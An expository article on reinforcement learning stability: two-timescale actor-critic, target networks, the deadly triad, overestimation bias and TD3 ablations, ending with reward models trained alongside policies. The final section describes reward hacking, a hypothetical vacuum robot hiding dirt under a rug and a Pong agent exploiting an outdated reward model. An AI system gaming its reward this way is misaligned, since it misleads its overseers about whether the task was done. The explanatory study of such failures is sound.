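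This "critic-actor" algorithm provably converges to values as close to the optimum as one likes, if the limits on the policy's parameters are wide enough. Until then, the slow critic's estimates don't reflect the current policy. In the example, the actor may have chosen the best action from the start, so its real future cost is 10, but after three rounds the critic's estimate is still only 2.71.

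Their main experiments ran both algorithms for 100 million steps on grid worlds, where an agent moves between cells and the correct values can be computed exactly. The value error in the table is the distance between the critic's estimates and those values. The critic's step size was 1/(⌊n/100⌋ + 1)^k, where n is the number of updates so far, so a larger k means smaller steps.

| States | Critic's exponent k (actor-critic, critic-actor) | Value error (actor-critic, critic-actor) | Average reward (actor-critic, critic-actor) |
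|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.55, 1 | 79.3, 17.6 | 91.6, 92.2 |
| 1,000 | 0.75, 0.75 | 41.3, 41.5 | 91.7, 92.2 |
| 1,000 | 0.55, 0.95 | 80.9, 21.9 | 91.7, 91.7 |
| 400 | 0.75, 0.75 | 24.8, 23.4 | 86.5, 86.0 |
| 10,000 | 0.55, 0.95 | 370.1, 155.5 | 88.7, 88.8 |

Bhatnagar and colleagues conclude that there is no clear winner, though critic-actor is slightly better overall. The three large gaps in value error favor the slow critic but probably have little to do with which part is slower, since the two critics had almost the same error where their exponents were the same.

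Ordinary averaging of noise explains the errors well. The standard deviation left in an average is roughly proportional to the square root of its step size. If the updates were spread evenly over the 1,000 states, each state received about 100,000, and the final step sizes were about 0.022 for k = 0.55, 0.0056 for k = 0.75, 0.0014 for k = 0.95 and 0.001 for k = 1. Starting from the error of 79.3 at k = 0.55, the square-root rule predicts errors of 40, 20 and 17 for the other three, close to the measured values of about 41, 22 and 18. The average rewards were nearly equal, so the smaller errors didn't lead to better behaviour.

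Actor-critic and critic-actor also had similar value errors when the critic used a linear approximation or a neural network instead of a separate number for each state. In a larger grid world with linear approximation in both the actor and the critic, critic-actor did better than actor-critic and about as well as Q-learning, a standard method that learns values without a separate actor.

### Tracking a fact or setting a standard

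Bhatnagar and colleagues compare the slow and fast parts to the leader and follower in a Stackelberg game, where the leader moves and the follower responds. The slow part leads because the fast part always has time to respond to it. This comparison gives a way to decide which learning rate a scoring component should have.

A critic that predicts the cost of the current policy should update faster than the policy, because a slow rate makes its predictions out of date. A cost or reward model that represents what the designers want should update more slowly than the policy, so that the policy adapts to it. If the model were the faster of the two, it would settle at whatever x*(y) its training signal produced for the current policy, and the policy would in effect determine the standard it is judged by. A slow rate prevents this, but the model's own update rule can still move it to a bad value,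 as happens with the dirt penalty.

In critic-actor, the actor follows the slow critic without any such harm because the cost in the value-iteration formula never changes. The formula brings the critic to the same final values from almost any starting values. In LeCun's architecture, the intrinsic cost serves the same purpose as this fixed cost.

In image generation, a *generative adversarial network* trains a generator to make pictures and a discriminator to tell them from real ones. The generator learns from the discriminator's scores, so the discriminator, like a critic, should keep up with the generator's changes. Heusel, Ramsauer and colleagues (2017), in *GANs Trained by a Two Time-Scale Update Rule Converge to a Local Nash Equilibrium*, gave each network its own learning rate. As with a fast critic, the argument is that the discriminator can stay close to its best response if the generator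 changes slowly enough. Under conditions like Borkar's, including boundedness, they prove convergence to a local Nash equilibrium, where neither network can do better by making a small change on its own. They also reported better pictures than with a single rate.

The discriminator has an anchor, the collection of real pictures, but its scores are not a lasting standard of quality. For a given generator, the best discriminator assigns a picture the score

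p_real/(p_real + p_generated)

where the two terms are the probabilities of that picture among real and generated ones. As the generator improves, the scores for real and generated pictures approach each other. If the generator matches the real pictures exactly, every picture scores 1/2. A discriminator that has tracked its target perfectly can then no longer tell a good picture from a bad one. Anyone who wanted a stable judge of pictures would need to train and test it separately.

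### When the ratio of rates is constant

In deep learning, engineers usually keep the ratio between the two learning rates fixed, such as the 50 to 1 ratio between predictor and encoder in AdaJEPA, so the theorem no longer applies as stated. At best, the two parts stay near the limits it describes, with a persistent lag and some persistent jitter.

The stairs example shows both errors. With β at 0.001 and the critic's step size α at 0.01, the ratio β/α is 0.1. While the policy improves, the critic's estimate is 12.7% too high on average, because it partly reflects falls from when the robot was clumsier. Raising α to 0.1 cuts the ratio to 0.01 and the excess to 1.0%, but the estimate then averages over fewer runs. With the fall probability at 0.5 and the correct estimate at 5, the standard deviation of the estimate rises from 0.35 to 1.15. Lowering β instead would reduce the lag without adding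 noise, but the policy would improve more slowly. Shrinking step sizes remove both errors in the limit, which is why the theorem uses them. If the ratio goes above 1/4 in this example, the estimate and the fall probability overshoot their targets instead of approaching them steadily.

Neural networks create a problem that no ratio of learning rates removes. The theorem requires a single fast equilibrium that varies smoothly with the slow part, but a trained network can settle in many different places. The best policy can also change abruptly after a small change in a cost. Suppose the robot can take a short route that leaves some dirt or a long one that leaves none. As the penalty for leaving dirt falls past the point where the two routes have equal total cost, the best policy switches from the long route to the short one, however slowly the penalty is moving. A policy that spreads its choices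 according to cost would switch more gradually, but the change would still be steep if the policy strongly preferred the lower-cost route.

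## Target networks in Q-learning

A critic can go wrong even when the policy doesn't change, because temporal-difference learning trains it partly on its own later estimates. This is *bootstrapping*, and it saves waiting for all the future rewards. In Q-learning, the critic Q(s, a) estimates the future reward from taking action a in state s, and the target for each update is

r + γ·max over a′ of Q(s′, a′)

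where r is the reward, s′ is the next state and γ is the discount factor. If the reward is 1, the best estimate in the next state is 8 and γ = 0.9, the target is 8.2. But the update that moves Q(s, a) towards 8.2 may also change the 8, because the same parameters produce both numbers. If the 8 comes from a target network instead, it stays put while the critic approaches 8.2.

### Copying all at once or a little at a time

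DeepMind's *deep Q-network*, or DQN (2015), learned to play Atari games from the screen image. Gradient descent trained one copy of the critic, the *online network*, towards values from a second copy, the target network. Every 10,000 updates, the program copied the online network's parameters into the target network, which otherwise stayed fixed. *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning* (2015) uses τ for the number of steps between copies, but many later papers use τ for the update rate ε.

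DQN also had a *replay buffer*, which stored the last million transitions and supplied random samples of them for training. DeepMind's researchers switched each component off in short runs of 10 million frames, and reported the best average score from each setting:

| Game | Replay and target network | Replay only | Target network only | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 316.8 | 240.7 | 10.2 | 3.2 |
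| Enduro | 1,006.3 | 831.4 | 141.9 | 29.1 |
| River Raid | 7,446.6 | 4,102.8 | 2,867.7 | 1,453.0 |
| Seaquest | 2,894.4 | 822.6 | 1,003.0 | 275.8 |
| Space Invaders | 1,088.9 | 826.3 | 373.2 | 302.0 |

When the agent used experience replay, removing the target network cut its score by 17% to 72%, depending on the game. Removing replay but keeping the target network lowered the score more in every game except Seaquest. The target network therefore helped the agent learn, but game scores don't measure how accurate the agent's value estimates were.

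*Deep deterministic policy gradient*, or DDPG, is a method for continuous actions such as the forces on a robot's joints. It updates the target network after every training step by the EMA rule, with a momentum of 0.999. It also keeps a slow copy of its actor. In *CrossNorm*, Bhatt, Argus and colleagues (2019) trained DDPG without target networks on four simulated robots, and it didn't learn to control any of them.

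### The deadly triad in two states

Researchers call the combination of bootstrapping, function approximation and off-policy learning the *deadly triad*. In function approximation, states share parameters instead of each having its own number. In off-policy learning, the data come from a different policy than the one the critic evaluates. Zhang, Yao and Whiteson (2021) explain in *Breaking the Deadly Triad with a Target Network* that bootstrapping usually reduces variance, function approximation copes with large problems, and off-policy data are often safer and cheaper to collect. When all three are combined, the estimates are usually not guaranteed to stay finite.

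John Tsitsiklis and Benjamin Van Roy devised an example that is small enough to work by hand. From the first of two states the agent always moves to the second, where it stays. Every reward is zero, so the correct value of both states is zero. The critic has a single weight w, and values the first state at w and the second at 2w. Let γ be 0.9 and the step size 0.1, and suppose that all the updates come from the first state. The target is then 0.9 × 2w = 1.8w, and each update gives

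w ← w + 0.1·(1.8w − w) = 1.08w

Raising w towards the target raises the target by 1.8 times as much, so w never catches up. It grows 2.16-fold in ten updates.

The estimate diverges only if more than about a third of the updates come from the first state. An update from the second state would multiply w by 0.96, and an agent that learned from its own experience would spend nearly all its time in that state.

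Now let a target network with weight w̄ supply the value of the second state. The update becomes

w ← w + 0.1·(1.8w̄ − w)

While w̄ is fixed, w approaches 1.8w̄. If the copy happens every ten updates, w gets only part of the way, and each copy multiplies w̄ by 1.52. If the interval is long enough for w to fit its target completely, the factor is 1.8. The table shows the slow copy's weight, w̄, when both weights start at 1. The first row has no slow copy, so it shows w.

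| Target network | After 1,000 updates | After 100,000 updates |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10³³ | 10³³⁴² |
| Copy every 10 updates | 10¹⁸ | 10¹⁸²¹ |
| Copy every 1,000 updates | 1.8 | 3 × 10²⁵ |
| Copy every 10,000 updates, as in DQN | 1 | 357 |
| EMA with ε = 0.001, as in DDPG | 2.2 | 10³⁴ |

The weight still grows without limit at DQN's interval, although this critic would look perfectly steady for 1,000 updates. The correct answer in every row is zero.

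Updating the target network less often can even cause divergence. Suppose the critic values the second state at −2w instead of 2w. Each ordinary update then multiplies w by 0.72, so the estimate converges. If the target network copies w every ten updates, w is multiplied by −0.82 from one copy to the next, and the estimate still converges. With a copy every 20 updates, the factor is −1.46, so the estimate alternates in sign and grows in size.

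### When the slow copy does prevent divergence

If a target network stays fixed until the online network has fitted its targets, the learner is in effect running an algorithm that computes a target for every state in the data, finds the parameters that fit those targets best, and repeats. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) proves this equivalence for a method that infers rewards from recorded behaviour. It concludes that a target network makes learning steadier but can't make a critic converge if repeated fitting itself fails to converge.

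Repeated fitting fails in the two-state example because one weight has to set the values of both states. Suppose the critic has a second weight u, values the second state at 2w + u, and averages the corrections for both states in each update. Without a target network, w and u swing back and forth, and the swings double in size about every 92 updates. With a copy every 100 updates, they shrink by about 12% per copy. The two weights can fit any pair of values, so complete fitting gives each state exactly 0.9 times the old value of the second state, and the error has to shrink. On the same data, the critic with only one weight would still diverge, its weight growing by 8% per copy.

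A target network can turn divergence into convergence if the critic is flexible enough. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) summarises a 2023 result for DQN that has a similar requirement. If the network can represent the true Q exactly, the largest error in its estimates shrinks in proportion to 1/√N, where N is the number of transitions in the replay buffer. Nobody can check this condition directly in a large problem, because the true Q is unknown.

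### The target network as the thing being trained

Fellows, Smith and Whiteson (2023), in *Why Target Networks Stabilise Temporal Difference Methods*, analyse periodic copying by removing the online network from the equations. After each copy, the online network starts from the target parameters, takes k gradient steps towards fixed targets, and then becomes the new target network, so the k steps add up to one large update of the target parameters. Fellows et al. conclude that the algorithm really optimises the target network, and the online network only carries out the intermediate steps.

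In the two-state example with step size α, that large update is

w̄ ← [1.8 − 0.8·(1 − α)^k]·w̄

If α shrinks towards zero while k stays the same, the factor approaches 1 + 0.8kα, the same as for k ordinary updates without a target network. The online network hardly moves between copies, so the target network is hardly out of date. Fellows and colleagues prove more generally that, with diminishing step sizes and a fixed k, periodic copying needs the same condition for convergence as ordinary temporal-difference learning, so it does not make a divergent method converge.

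Constant steps are different, and engineers often use them in practice. The theorem then has two main conditions. Complete fitting must bring the parameters closer to the fixed point each time, and α must be small enough for the gradient steps between copies to converge. Let F be the largest factor by which complete fitting multiplies the error, T the corresponding factor for one ordinary update, and λ the smallest curvature of the fitting problem. Training is then stable if

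k > 1 + [log(1 − F) − log(T + F)] / log(1 − αλ)

For F = 0.85, T = 1.5, α = 0.1 and λ = 1, 28 steps between copies are enough. If λ is 0.1, fitting is slower and the number rises to 275. The formula has no solution if F is 1 or more, as in the two-state example, where F is 1.8. The conditions are stricter than necessary, since the critic with the extra weight converges without meeting them. Because the step size doesn't shrink, some jitter around the fixed point remains.

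They tested this on a problem by Leemon Baird that is known for making off-policy learning diverge. All the rewards are zero, and the policy under evaluation always moves to one state, which appears too rarely in the data. With α = 0.01 and γ = 0.99, the estimates diverged for k = 1 and, more slowly, for k = 5 and k = 10. They converged when k was 500 or more. In its usual form the problem has seven states and eight weights, so the critic, like the two-state critic with the extra weight, can fit any set of values.

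Fellows and colleagues also propose a regulariser that, they argue, can always satisfy the condition on complete fitting without moving the fixed point. It includes a pull on the online weights towards the target weights, which vanishes when the two agree. In the original two-state example, a pull of strength η changes the factor per copy to

(1.8 + η)/(1 + η)

With η = 7 the factor is 1.1, and no value of η brings it down to 1. Their full regulariser has another setting that can reduce the factor below 1 in this example, but only where the gradient steps between copies diverge. As in the linear model, pulling towards a moving copy slows the drift but doesn't limit how far it goes.

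### A penalty that stops the growth, and its price

Zhang and colleagues pull the weights towards zero instead, and zero doesn't move. This is *ridge regularisation*, which adds a penalty ηw² to the squared error. In the two-state example the online weight then minimises (w − 1.8w̄)² + ηw², so with complete fitting each copy multiplies the weight by

1.8/(1 + η)

This is less than 1 when η is greater than 0.8. With η = 1, for example, the weight shrinks by 10% per copy.

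The ridge penalty also changes the values the critic converges to. If the first state has a reward of 1, the correct values are 1 and 0. The weight then converges to 1/(η − 0.8), and the critic's estimates for the two states are (5, 10) for η = 1, (1, 2) for η = 1.8, and (0.25, 0.5) for η = 4.8. None of these critics is right about both states. In general, ordinary temporal-difference learning with linear features is a way to solve Aw = b for the weights w, where A and b depend on the features, the rewards and the data. The ridge penalty changes this equation to (A + ηI)w = b.

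The full algorithm has two projections as well:

θ ← Γ₁(θ + β·(Γ₂(w) − θ))

Here θ is the target weights and β is their step size. The projections Γ₁ and Γ₂ shorten any weight vector that is longer than a set limit, and Γ₂ has the lower limit. Γ₂ limits the online weights that enter the average, which makes the target network move slowly and keeps θ from getting stuck at Γ₁'s limit. If both limits are large enough, the projections don't affect where the weights end up, and only the ridge term causes bias. Without the ridge term, the projections would still keep the two-state estimate finite, but it would settle at Γ₂'s limit, which the designers chose for the proof.

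Zhang and colleagues prove convergence with shrinking step sizes. This is consistent with the negative result about periodic copying, because in their algorithm β shrinks faster than the online network's step size, which gives the online network time to fit its targets completely, whereas a fixed k does not. Their theorem also requires the features to be small relative to √η. Designers can meet this condition by scaling the features down, but the critic then needs larger weights to produce the same estimates, so the same η penalises it more.

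The bias can be worth having because the ordinary solution can be badly wrong. In an example by J. Zico Kolter with two states and a critic that can almost represent the true values, the ordinary solution's error becomes arbitrarily large when about 71% of the data come from one state. A penalty of 0.01 didn't prevent this, but penalties of 0.02 and 0.03 kept the error bounded.

For a fixed policy, a strong enough ridge penalty ensures convergence even without a target network. In the two-state example, the threshold is 0.8 with or without one. In Q-learning the policy changes with the estimates, and Zhang and colleagues could not show that the penalty alone is enough. Their proof for that case needs the target network because it turns each stage into ordinary least-squares regression. On Baird's problem, their algorithms converged without any penalty, while the standard ones diverged even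 with a mild one. The two-state example shows that the penalty weight η sometimes can't safely be zero, and Zhang and colleagues leave open when it can.

### Learning without a target network

A slow copy may be neither sufficient nor necessary for stability. In the same experiments in which plain DDPG failed, Bhatt and colleagues trained it successfully without target networks by using *CrossNorm*, a method that normalises the critic's internal features. Each update evaluates the critic on a stored state with the action an older policy took, and on the next state with the action the present policy would take. *CrossNorm* puts both inputs in one batch and subtracts each feature's average over that batch. On a fixed set of data, this subtraction alone prevented divergence.

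In the two-state example, the critic's features are 1 and 2, with an average of 1.5. Subtracting the average makes them −0.5 and 0.5, so the value of the first state is −0.5w and the target is 0.45w. Each update from the first state now multiplies w by 0.95, so the weight goes to zero without a slow copy. However, the critic can now only give the two states opposite values, which would fit most rewards poorly. This is less of a problem for a neural network with many features.

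*CrossQ* (Bhatt, Palenicek and colleagues, 2024) built the idea into a newer actor-critic method. Leading methods at the time updated the critic 20 times for each action in the environment. *CrossQ* learned at least as much from the same amount of experience, with far less computation. However, *Scaling CrossQ with Weight Normalization* (2025) found the method brittle and sensitive to its settings on a set of simulated control tasks, and stabilised it by normalising the weights as well as the features. This also allowed more updates per action. According to *Scaling Off-Policy Reinforcement Learning with Batch and Weight Normalization* (2025), the combination with five updates per action was competitive with another method that used ten.

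The gain doesn't carry over fully to every method. *Actor-Free Continuous Control via Structurally Maximizable Q-Functions* (2025) removed the target network from a method with no separate actor and added batch normalisation. In a preliminary test on one task, controlling a simulated walking robot, the agent learned faster at first but reached about the same final performance.

*Simplifying Deep Temporal Difference Learning* (Gallici, Fellows and colleagues, 2024) makes the most thorough case against target networks. Its method, PQN, has neither a target network nor a large replay buffer. It collects fresh experience from many copies of the environment at once and uses *layer normalisation*, which rescales each input's features to a standard average and spread. The next state's features then can't be much larger than the present state's. That difference in size caused the divergence in the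 two-state example, where the second feature was twice the first.

They prove that a wide enough network with layer normalisation and a small ridge-type penalty converges, even with off-policy data. Normalisation limits the instability however much the data differ from the policy's own experience, and the penalty counters the instability that remains in the final layer. They advise using the penalty sparingly because a large one pulls the solution towards zero. In their experiments, only Baird's problem required it. They also note that convergence doesn't guarantee accurate values.

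On the Atari games, PQN matched the median score of Rainbow, an extended version of DQN, in about a fiftieth of the training time, although Rainbow needed slightly fewer frames. PQN reached human-level scores in 40 of 57 games. On Craftax, an open-ended survival game, a version of PQN with memory scored 16%, compared with 15.3% for a version of PPO, the usual baseline. Adding a replay buffer of a million transitions did not change final performance but made training about six times slower.

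PQN also relies less on bootstrapping. Its targets are *λ-returns*, which work backwards through a short stretch of experience:

R(t) = r(t) + γ·[λ·R(t + 1) + (1 − λ)·max over a′ of Q(s(t + 1), a′)]

With λ = 0 this is the ordinary Q-learning target, and a larger λ gives more weight to rewards the agent has received. In a test on ten Atari games, λ = 0.65 did much better than λ = 0. Observed rewards are a more reliable reference than any copy of the critic, slow or fast, because the critic's errors can't change them. But λ = 0.65 isn't always enough by itself to prevent divergence. In the original two-state example, with a long stretch of experience, it lowers the growth factor under complete fitting only from 1.8 to 1.52, and the estimate would converge only for λ above 0.89.

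## A critic whose errors the policy seeks out

The maximum over actions in the Q-learning target causes *maximisation bias*, a tendency for the critic to be too optimistic even when its estimates stay finite. Suppose a robot can choose among ten actions that all have a true value of zero, and the critic's estimate for each has an independent, normally distributed error with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one. The robot takes the action with the highest estimate, which averages 1.54. That average would be 0.56 with two actions and 2.51 with a hundred.

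The distribution of the errors affects the size of the bias but not its direction. *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning* proves that if m actions are equally good and the errors in their estimates sum to zero and have a mean square of C, the highest estimate is too high by at least √(C/(m − 1)). For ten actions and C = 1, this lower bound is 1/3, and it is reached when the critic overrates nine actions by 1/3 and underrates the tenth by 3.

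Bootstrapping makes the bias larger. If every state has ten such actions, every reward is zero and γ is 0.9, each round of fitting changes the average estimate B to 0.9·(B + 1.54). B therefore rises towards 13.8, although the correct value is still zero.

The policy puts a one-sided pressure on the critic by choosing which of its errors matter. An overrated action enters the targets for earlier states, so its error spreads. An underrated action has less effect, because the policy avoids it. Trying the overrated action does produce data that correct its estimate, and in a small table of values this eventually works. In a neural network the correction also changes the estimates for other actions, and the policy can move on to whichever of them now looks best. (A learned reward model faces the same selection.)

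DQN chooses and values the next action with the same slow copy. Averaging over time reduces only errors that change over time. If the ten errors were new at every step, an EMA copy with a momentum of 0.999 would reduce the bias from 1.54 to 0.03. If half of each error's variance came from a lasting flaw in the network, the bias would be 1.09. If all of it did, the bias would remain 1.54 at any momentum below one.

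### The same bias without a maximum

DDPG's target contains no explicit maximum, since its actor climbs the critic's gradient a little at a time. Fujimoto, van Hoof and Meger (2018), in *Addressing Function Approximation Error in Actor-Critic Methods*, showed that this is enough to cause overestimation. Their proof compares two small changes to the same policy. One follows the gradient of the learned critic, and the other follows the gradient of the true value, which nobody knows during training. If the steps are small enough and the critic doesn't underrate the second policy on average, then

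critic's value of the first ≥ critic's value of the second ≥ true value of the second ≥ true value of the first

The critic therefore estimates the trained policy's value to be at least as high as it really is. The excess may be tiny after one update, but the next update starts from a policy whose value the critic already overestimates.

To test whether this mattered in practice, Fujimoto and colleagues trained DDPG for a million steps on two simulated walking robots, the one-legged Hopper and the two-legged Walker2d. They averaged the critic's estimates over 10,000 states and compared the result with the rewards that the current policy collected in 1,000 episodes, starting from states in the replay buffer. The critic clearly overestimated on both robots, despite DDPG's slow target networks, which had an update rate of 0.005 in their retuned version.

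### Why the slow copy was a poor second opinion

*Double Q-learning* removes the bias by using two critics, one to choose the action and the other to value it. In the ten-action example, the second critic's error for the chosen action averages zero if the two critics' errors are independent. Double DQN, the version for deep networks, avoids training a second critic by choosing the action with the online network and valuing it with the target network. *Deep Double Q-learning* (2025) notes that Double DQN removes only part of the bias.

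In an actor-critic method, Fujimoto and colleagues let the current policy choose the next action and the target critic estimate its value, but overestimation was about as large as in DDPG. They attribute this to the policy changing so slowly that the current and target critics remain too similar to give independent estimates. This is an inference, since they report no direct measurement of how similar the critics' errors were, but simple arithmetic supports it. With an update rate of 0.005, the target critic runs about 200 updates behind the current one, so an error that lasts much longer than that will be in both.

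Fujimoto and colleagues then trained two critics, each with its own actor, and used each critic to value the other actor's choices. This reduced the overestimation but did not eliminate it. The critics were not independent either, because they learned from the same replay buffer and from each other's estimates. In some states, the second critic rated an action even higher than the first did. They therefore used the lower of the two estimates, a method they call *clipped double Q-learning*.

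The table shows the results of applying these methods to the ten actions. The first critic always chooses the action. An error's lifetime is the number of updates it takes for the error's correlation with its earlier value to fall to 0.37.

| Value used for the chosen action | Average error |
|---|---|
| First critic | 1.54 |
| Slow copy (ε = 0.005), errors with a lifetime of 200 updates | 0.77 |
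| Slow copy (ε = 0.005), errors with a lifetime of 10,000 updates | 1.51 |
| Independent second critic | 0 |
| Lower of the two, independent errors | −0.05 |
| Lower of the two, errors with a correlation of 0.9 | 1.28 |

A much slower copy would be more independent, but it would estimate the value of an outdated policy's actions. Taking the lower of two critics' estimates helps only when the critics disagree, so it doesn't correct a mistake they both make.

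### Hopper with a fixed and a learning policy

DDPG overestimates values even though its target networks update slowly. To test the effect of slow targets, Fujimoto and colleagues trained critics on Hopper, updating the target networks of both the actor and the critic at rates of 1, 0.1 and 0.01. A rate of 1 copies the current network at every step, which is equivalent to having no target network. They plotted the estimated value of a randomly selected state, first with a fixed policy and then with one that kept learning from the critic.

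With the fixed policy, the estimates converged similarly at all three rates, though they were more volatile without a target network. When the policy was learning, the estimates diverged wildly with the fast-updating targets. Fujimoto and colleagues conclude that the critic and the policy caused the divergence together, because a poor critic makes the policy worse and a worse policy leads to further overestimation.

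Divergence can also occur under a fixed policy, as the two-state example showed, so the result needn't hold for every task. But it shows that a test with a fixed policy can miss a serious instability. Slow targets kept the estimates from diverging on Hopper, but DDPG's critic still settled on values that were too high.

Small errors can add up to a large overestimate. If each update leaves the critic's estimate 0.1 above its target at every state, and γ is 0.99, the errors add up to 0.1/(1 − 0.99) = 10. Errors of varying sign would largely cancel, but a policy that chooses actions with high estimates makes positive errors more common.

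### The three changes in TD3

*Twin delayed DDPG*, or TD3, is the algorithm that came out of this work. At each step it samples 100 stored transitions and does the following:

1. The target actor proposes an action for the next state, and the program adds random noise with a standard deviation of 0.2, limited to ±0.5.
2. Two target critics value that action. The lower value, multiplied by γ and added to the observed reward, becomes the target for both current critics.
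3. Both critics take a gradient step towards the target.
4. At every second step, the actor follows the gradient of the first critic, and all the target networks move 0.5% of the way towards their current versions.

The minimum in step 2 counters overestimation bias. It can make the critic too pessimistic, but Fujimoto and colleagues consider this far preferable to overestimation, because the policy avoids underestimated actions and so doesn't spread their values. The minimum also favours states where the critics are more certain. If the two critics' errors are independent with standard deviation σ, the lower error averages −0.56σ, so greater uncertainty means a lower score.

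The delay in step 4 makes the policy update less often than the critics, which get two updates for each policy update, in line with the two-timescale theory of Konda and Tsitsiklis. Fujimoto and colleagues expected a longer delay to reduce errors further, but they trained the critics only once per time step, so a longer delay would have left the policy with too little training.

Smoothing, the noise in step 1, averages over neighbouring actions instead of over time. Suppose the critic overrates all actions within 0.1 of some action by 1. The noise stays within that range 38% of the time, so the target is too high by only 0.38 on average, even if the flaw never goes away. But smoothing barely affects a flaw that covers a wide range of actions, and it blurs any real narrow peak in value.

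### What each change contributed

To measure how much each change contributed, Fujimoto and colleagues removed the changes one at a time, and also added each one alone to their retuned DDPG. The scores are average rewards at the end of ten runs of a million steps each. HalfCheetah is a simulated two-legged runner, and Ant is a four-legged one.

| Method | HalfCheetah | Hopper | Walker2d | Ant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
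| TD3 | 9,533 | 3,305 | 4,565 | 4,185 |
| TD3 without the delay | 9,591 | 2,407 | 4,696 | 3,754 |
| TD3 without smoothing | 8,988 | 2,393 | 4,034 | 4,155 |
| TD3 without the minimum | 9,793 | 1,837 | 2,579 | 850 |
| Retuned DDPG | 8,401 | 1,062 | 2,362 | 564 |
| Retuned DDPG with the delay | 7,589 | 1,465 | 2,460 | 896 |
| Retuned DDPG with smoothing | 9,023 | 908 | 2,961 | 872 |
| Retuned DDPG with the minimum | 6,470 | 1,134 | 3,979 | 3,819 |

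The minimum made the largest difference. Removing it lowered the score by 80% on Ant and by about 44% on Hopper and Walker2d, and adding it to DDPG raised the Ant score almost sevenfold. Removing the delay lowered the score by 27% on Hopper and 10% on Ant, and changed it little elsewhere. On Hopper, no single change affected the score much by itself, but all three together tripled it.

On HalfCheetah, the exception, TD3 did slightly better without the minimum, and a version that used the slow copy as the second critic scored highest of all, at 10,307. TD3's best scores on this task had a standard deviation of 859 between runs, so differences of a few hundred points may be chance. Adding the minimum to DDPG lowered its score from 8,401 to 6,470, which is harder to attribute to chance and may mean that pessimism hurts performance on this task.

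Every row of the table includes slow target networks, so it can't show what they contributed. The scores also measure reward, not the critic's accuracy, though separate measurements on Hopper and Walker2d did show much less overestimation with the minimum.

Another approach is to limit how far the policy moves in each update. In *Error Controlled Actor-Critic Method to Reinforcement Learning*, Gao, Chao and colleagues (2021) derived a bound on the critic's error after a policy update. The bound is the sum of the critic's error against the previous targets and terms that depend on how much the policy has changed. They therefore penalised the KL divergence between successive policies. The error against the previous targets remains even if the policy stops changing, so the penalty limits new errors but doesn't remove old ones. They also kept the practice of using the lower of two critics' estimates.

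### What current methods keep

TD3 is still in use. *A Unified Dynamics Framework for Reinforcement Learning and Classical Control* (2026) trains controllers for an underwater robot that follows pipelines, and it uses all three of TD3's changes, including delayed actor updates, with one for every two critic updates. More often, newer methods keep some parts of TD3 and replace others.

*FlashSAC* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) builds on soft actor-critic, a related method that also rewards the policy for varying its actions. It uses two critics, the delay of two, and target networks with an update rate of 0.01. It adds limits on the size of the critic's weights, features and gradients to stop errors from building up through bootstrapping. Across more than 60 simulated tasks, it outperformed PPO and strong methods that learn from stored data. The ablations cover the new limits but not the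 minimum or the delay, so they don't show whether those older parts still matter.

Taking the minimum of the two critics has become the most disputed part. *Bigger, Regularized, Optimistic* (2024) omits this step, on the view that regularising the network may be enough to control overestimation. In *FastTD3* (Seo, Sferrazza and colleagues, 2025), the minimum generally worked better than the average when the networks had no layer normalisation. In *Learning Sim-to-Real Humanoid Locomotion in 15 Minutes* (Seo, Sferrazza and colleagues, 2025), which adds layer normalisation, the average worked better. The comparison used only a simulated humanoid walking on rough terrain, but it suggests that a network less prone to large errors benefits less from taking the minimum.

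*Towards General-Purpose Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025), which Fujimoto co-wrote, tests the minimum on a broader set of tasks. Its method, MR.Q, keeps the minimum and the smoothing but drops the delay, and it periodically updates its target networks with a full copy. Removing the minimum lowered the average score on five locomotion tasks by 0.09, on a scale where TD3 scores 1. Removing it made almost no difference on 28 other control tasks, whether the agent received joint positions or camera images. On Atari, the score rose by 0.13, but the uncertainty range for that change included zero. These effects are far smaller than the 80% loss on Ant in 2018.

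Some methods still depend on an explicit correction. *Distributional value gradients for stochastic environments* (2026) trains a critic that predicts a range of possible returns and discards the highest ones when it forms targets. Without this step, performance fell substantially.

How much pessimism is best also remains open. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the usual reason for preferring underestimates. They may slow improvement, whereas overestimates can lead the actor towards actions that only seem to have high value. But Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Estimation Bias with Representation Learning in TD Error-Driven Regularization*, made the balance between the two adjustable with a single setting and found that either bias can be useful, depending on the environment. *ADDQ* (2025) argues that one setting per task is too coarse, because the critic's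 uncertainty differs from state to state and the correction should vary with it.

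## Reward models retrained while a policy optimises against them

A policy can exploit errors in a learned reward model as it can in a critic, but the agent's own experience doesn't correct the reward model's errors. Suppose engineers train a reward model on people's tidiness ratings of room photographs, and a robot vacuum cleaner learns to hide dirt under the rug, where it doesn't show. If the engineers freeze the reward model, its scores won't drift, but hiding dirt will keep earning a high reward. If they keep training it on new photographs, the result depends on who supplies the labels. Labels from graders who lift the rug will correct the error. If the labels are instead based on the reward model's own earlier scores, it will learn to treat a lumpy rug as a sign of tidiness.

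A small learning rate is a compromise between freezing the reward model and retraining it, and it could have the faults of both. The model might adapt too slowly to close a loophole in time, yet still eventually fit its labels even if they are wrong.

### When the labels stop coming

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, trained agents to play Atari games and control simulated robots without showing them the score. People watched two clips of the agent, each one to two seconds long, and chose the better one. A reward model assigned a reward to each moment, and training fitted it to the choices with the formula

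P(clip 1 preferred) = exp(R₁)/(exp(R₁) + exp(R₂))

where R₁ and R₂ are the total predicted rewards for the clips. A difference of 1 between the totals, for example, predicts that people will choose the higher-scoring clip 73% of the time. Meanwhile the policy learned to maximise the predicted reward, and its latest behaviour supplied the next clips.

In one variant, all the comparisons came from the beginning of training. A program labelled them accurately using the true score, but the variant still did poorly. In Pong, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to win them, and played extremely long rallies that repeated the same sequence of events. Christiano and colleagues explain that the policy's behaviour had changed and the reward model had captured only part of the true reward. A beginner at Pong rarely scores, so the early clips probably contained much more evidence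 about losing points than about winning them.

The full method also collected labels at a rate inversely proportional to the number of steps so far, so the agent received as many labels between steps one million and two million as between two million and four million. For the Atari games, the reward model trained on only the latest 3,000 labels, so that new ones still carried enough weight. Even at this falling rate, the labels reflected the policy's changing behaviour better than a single early batch did.

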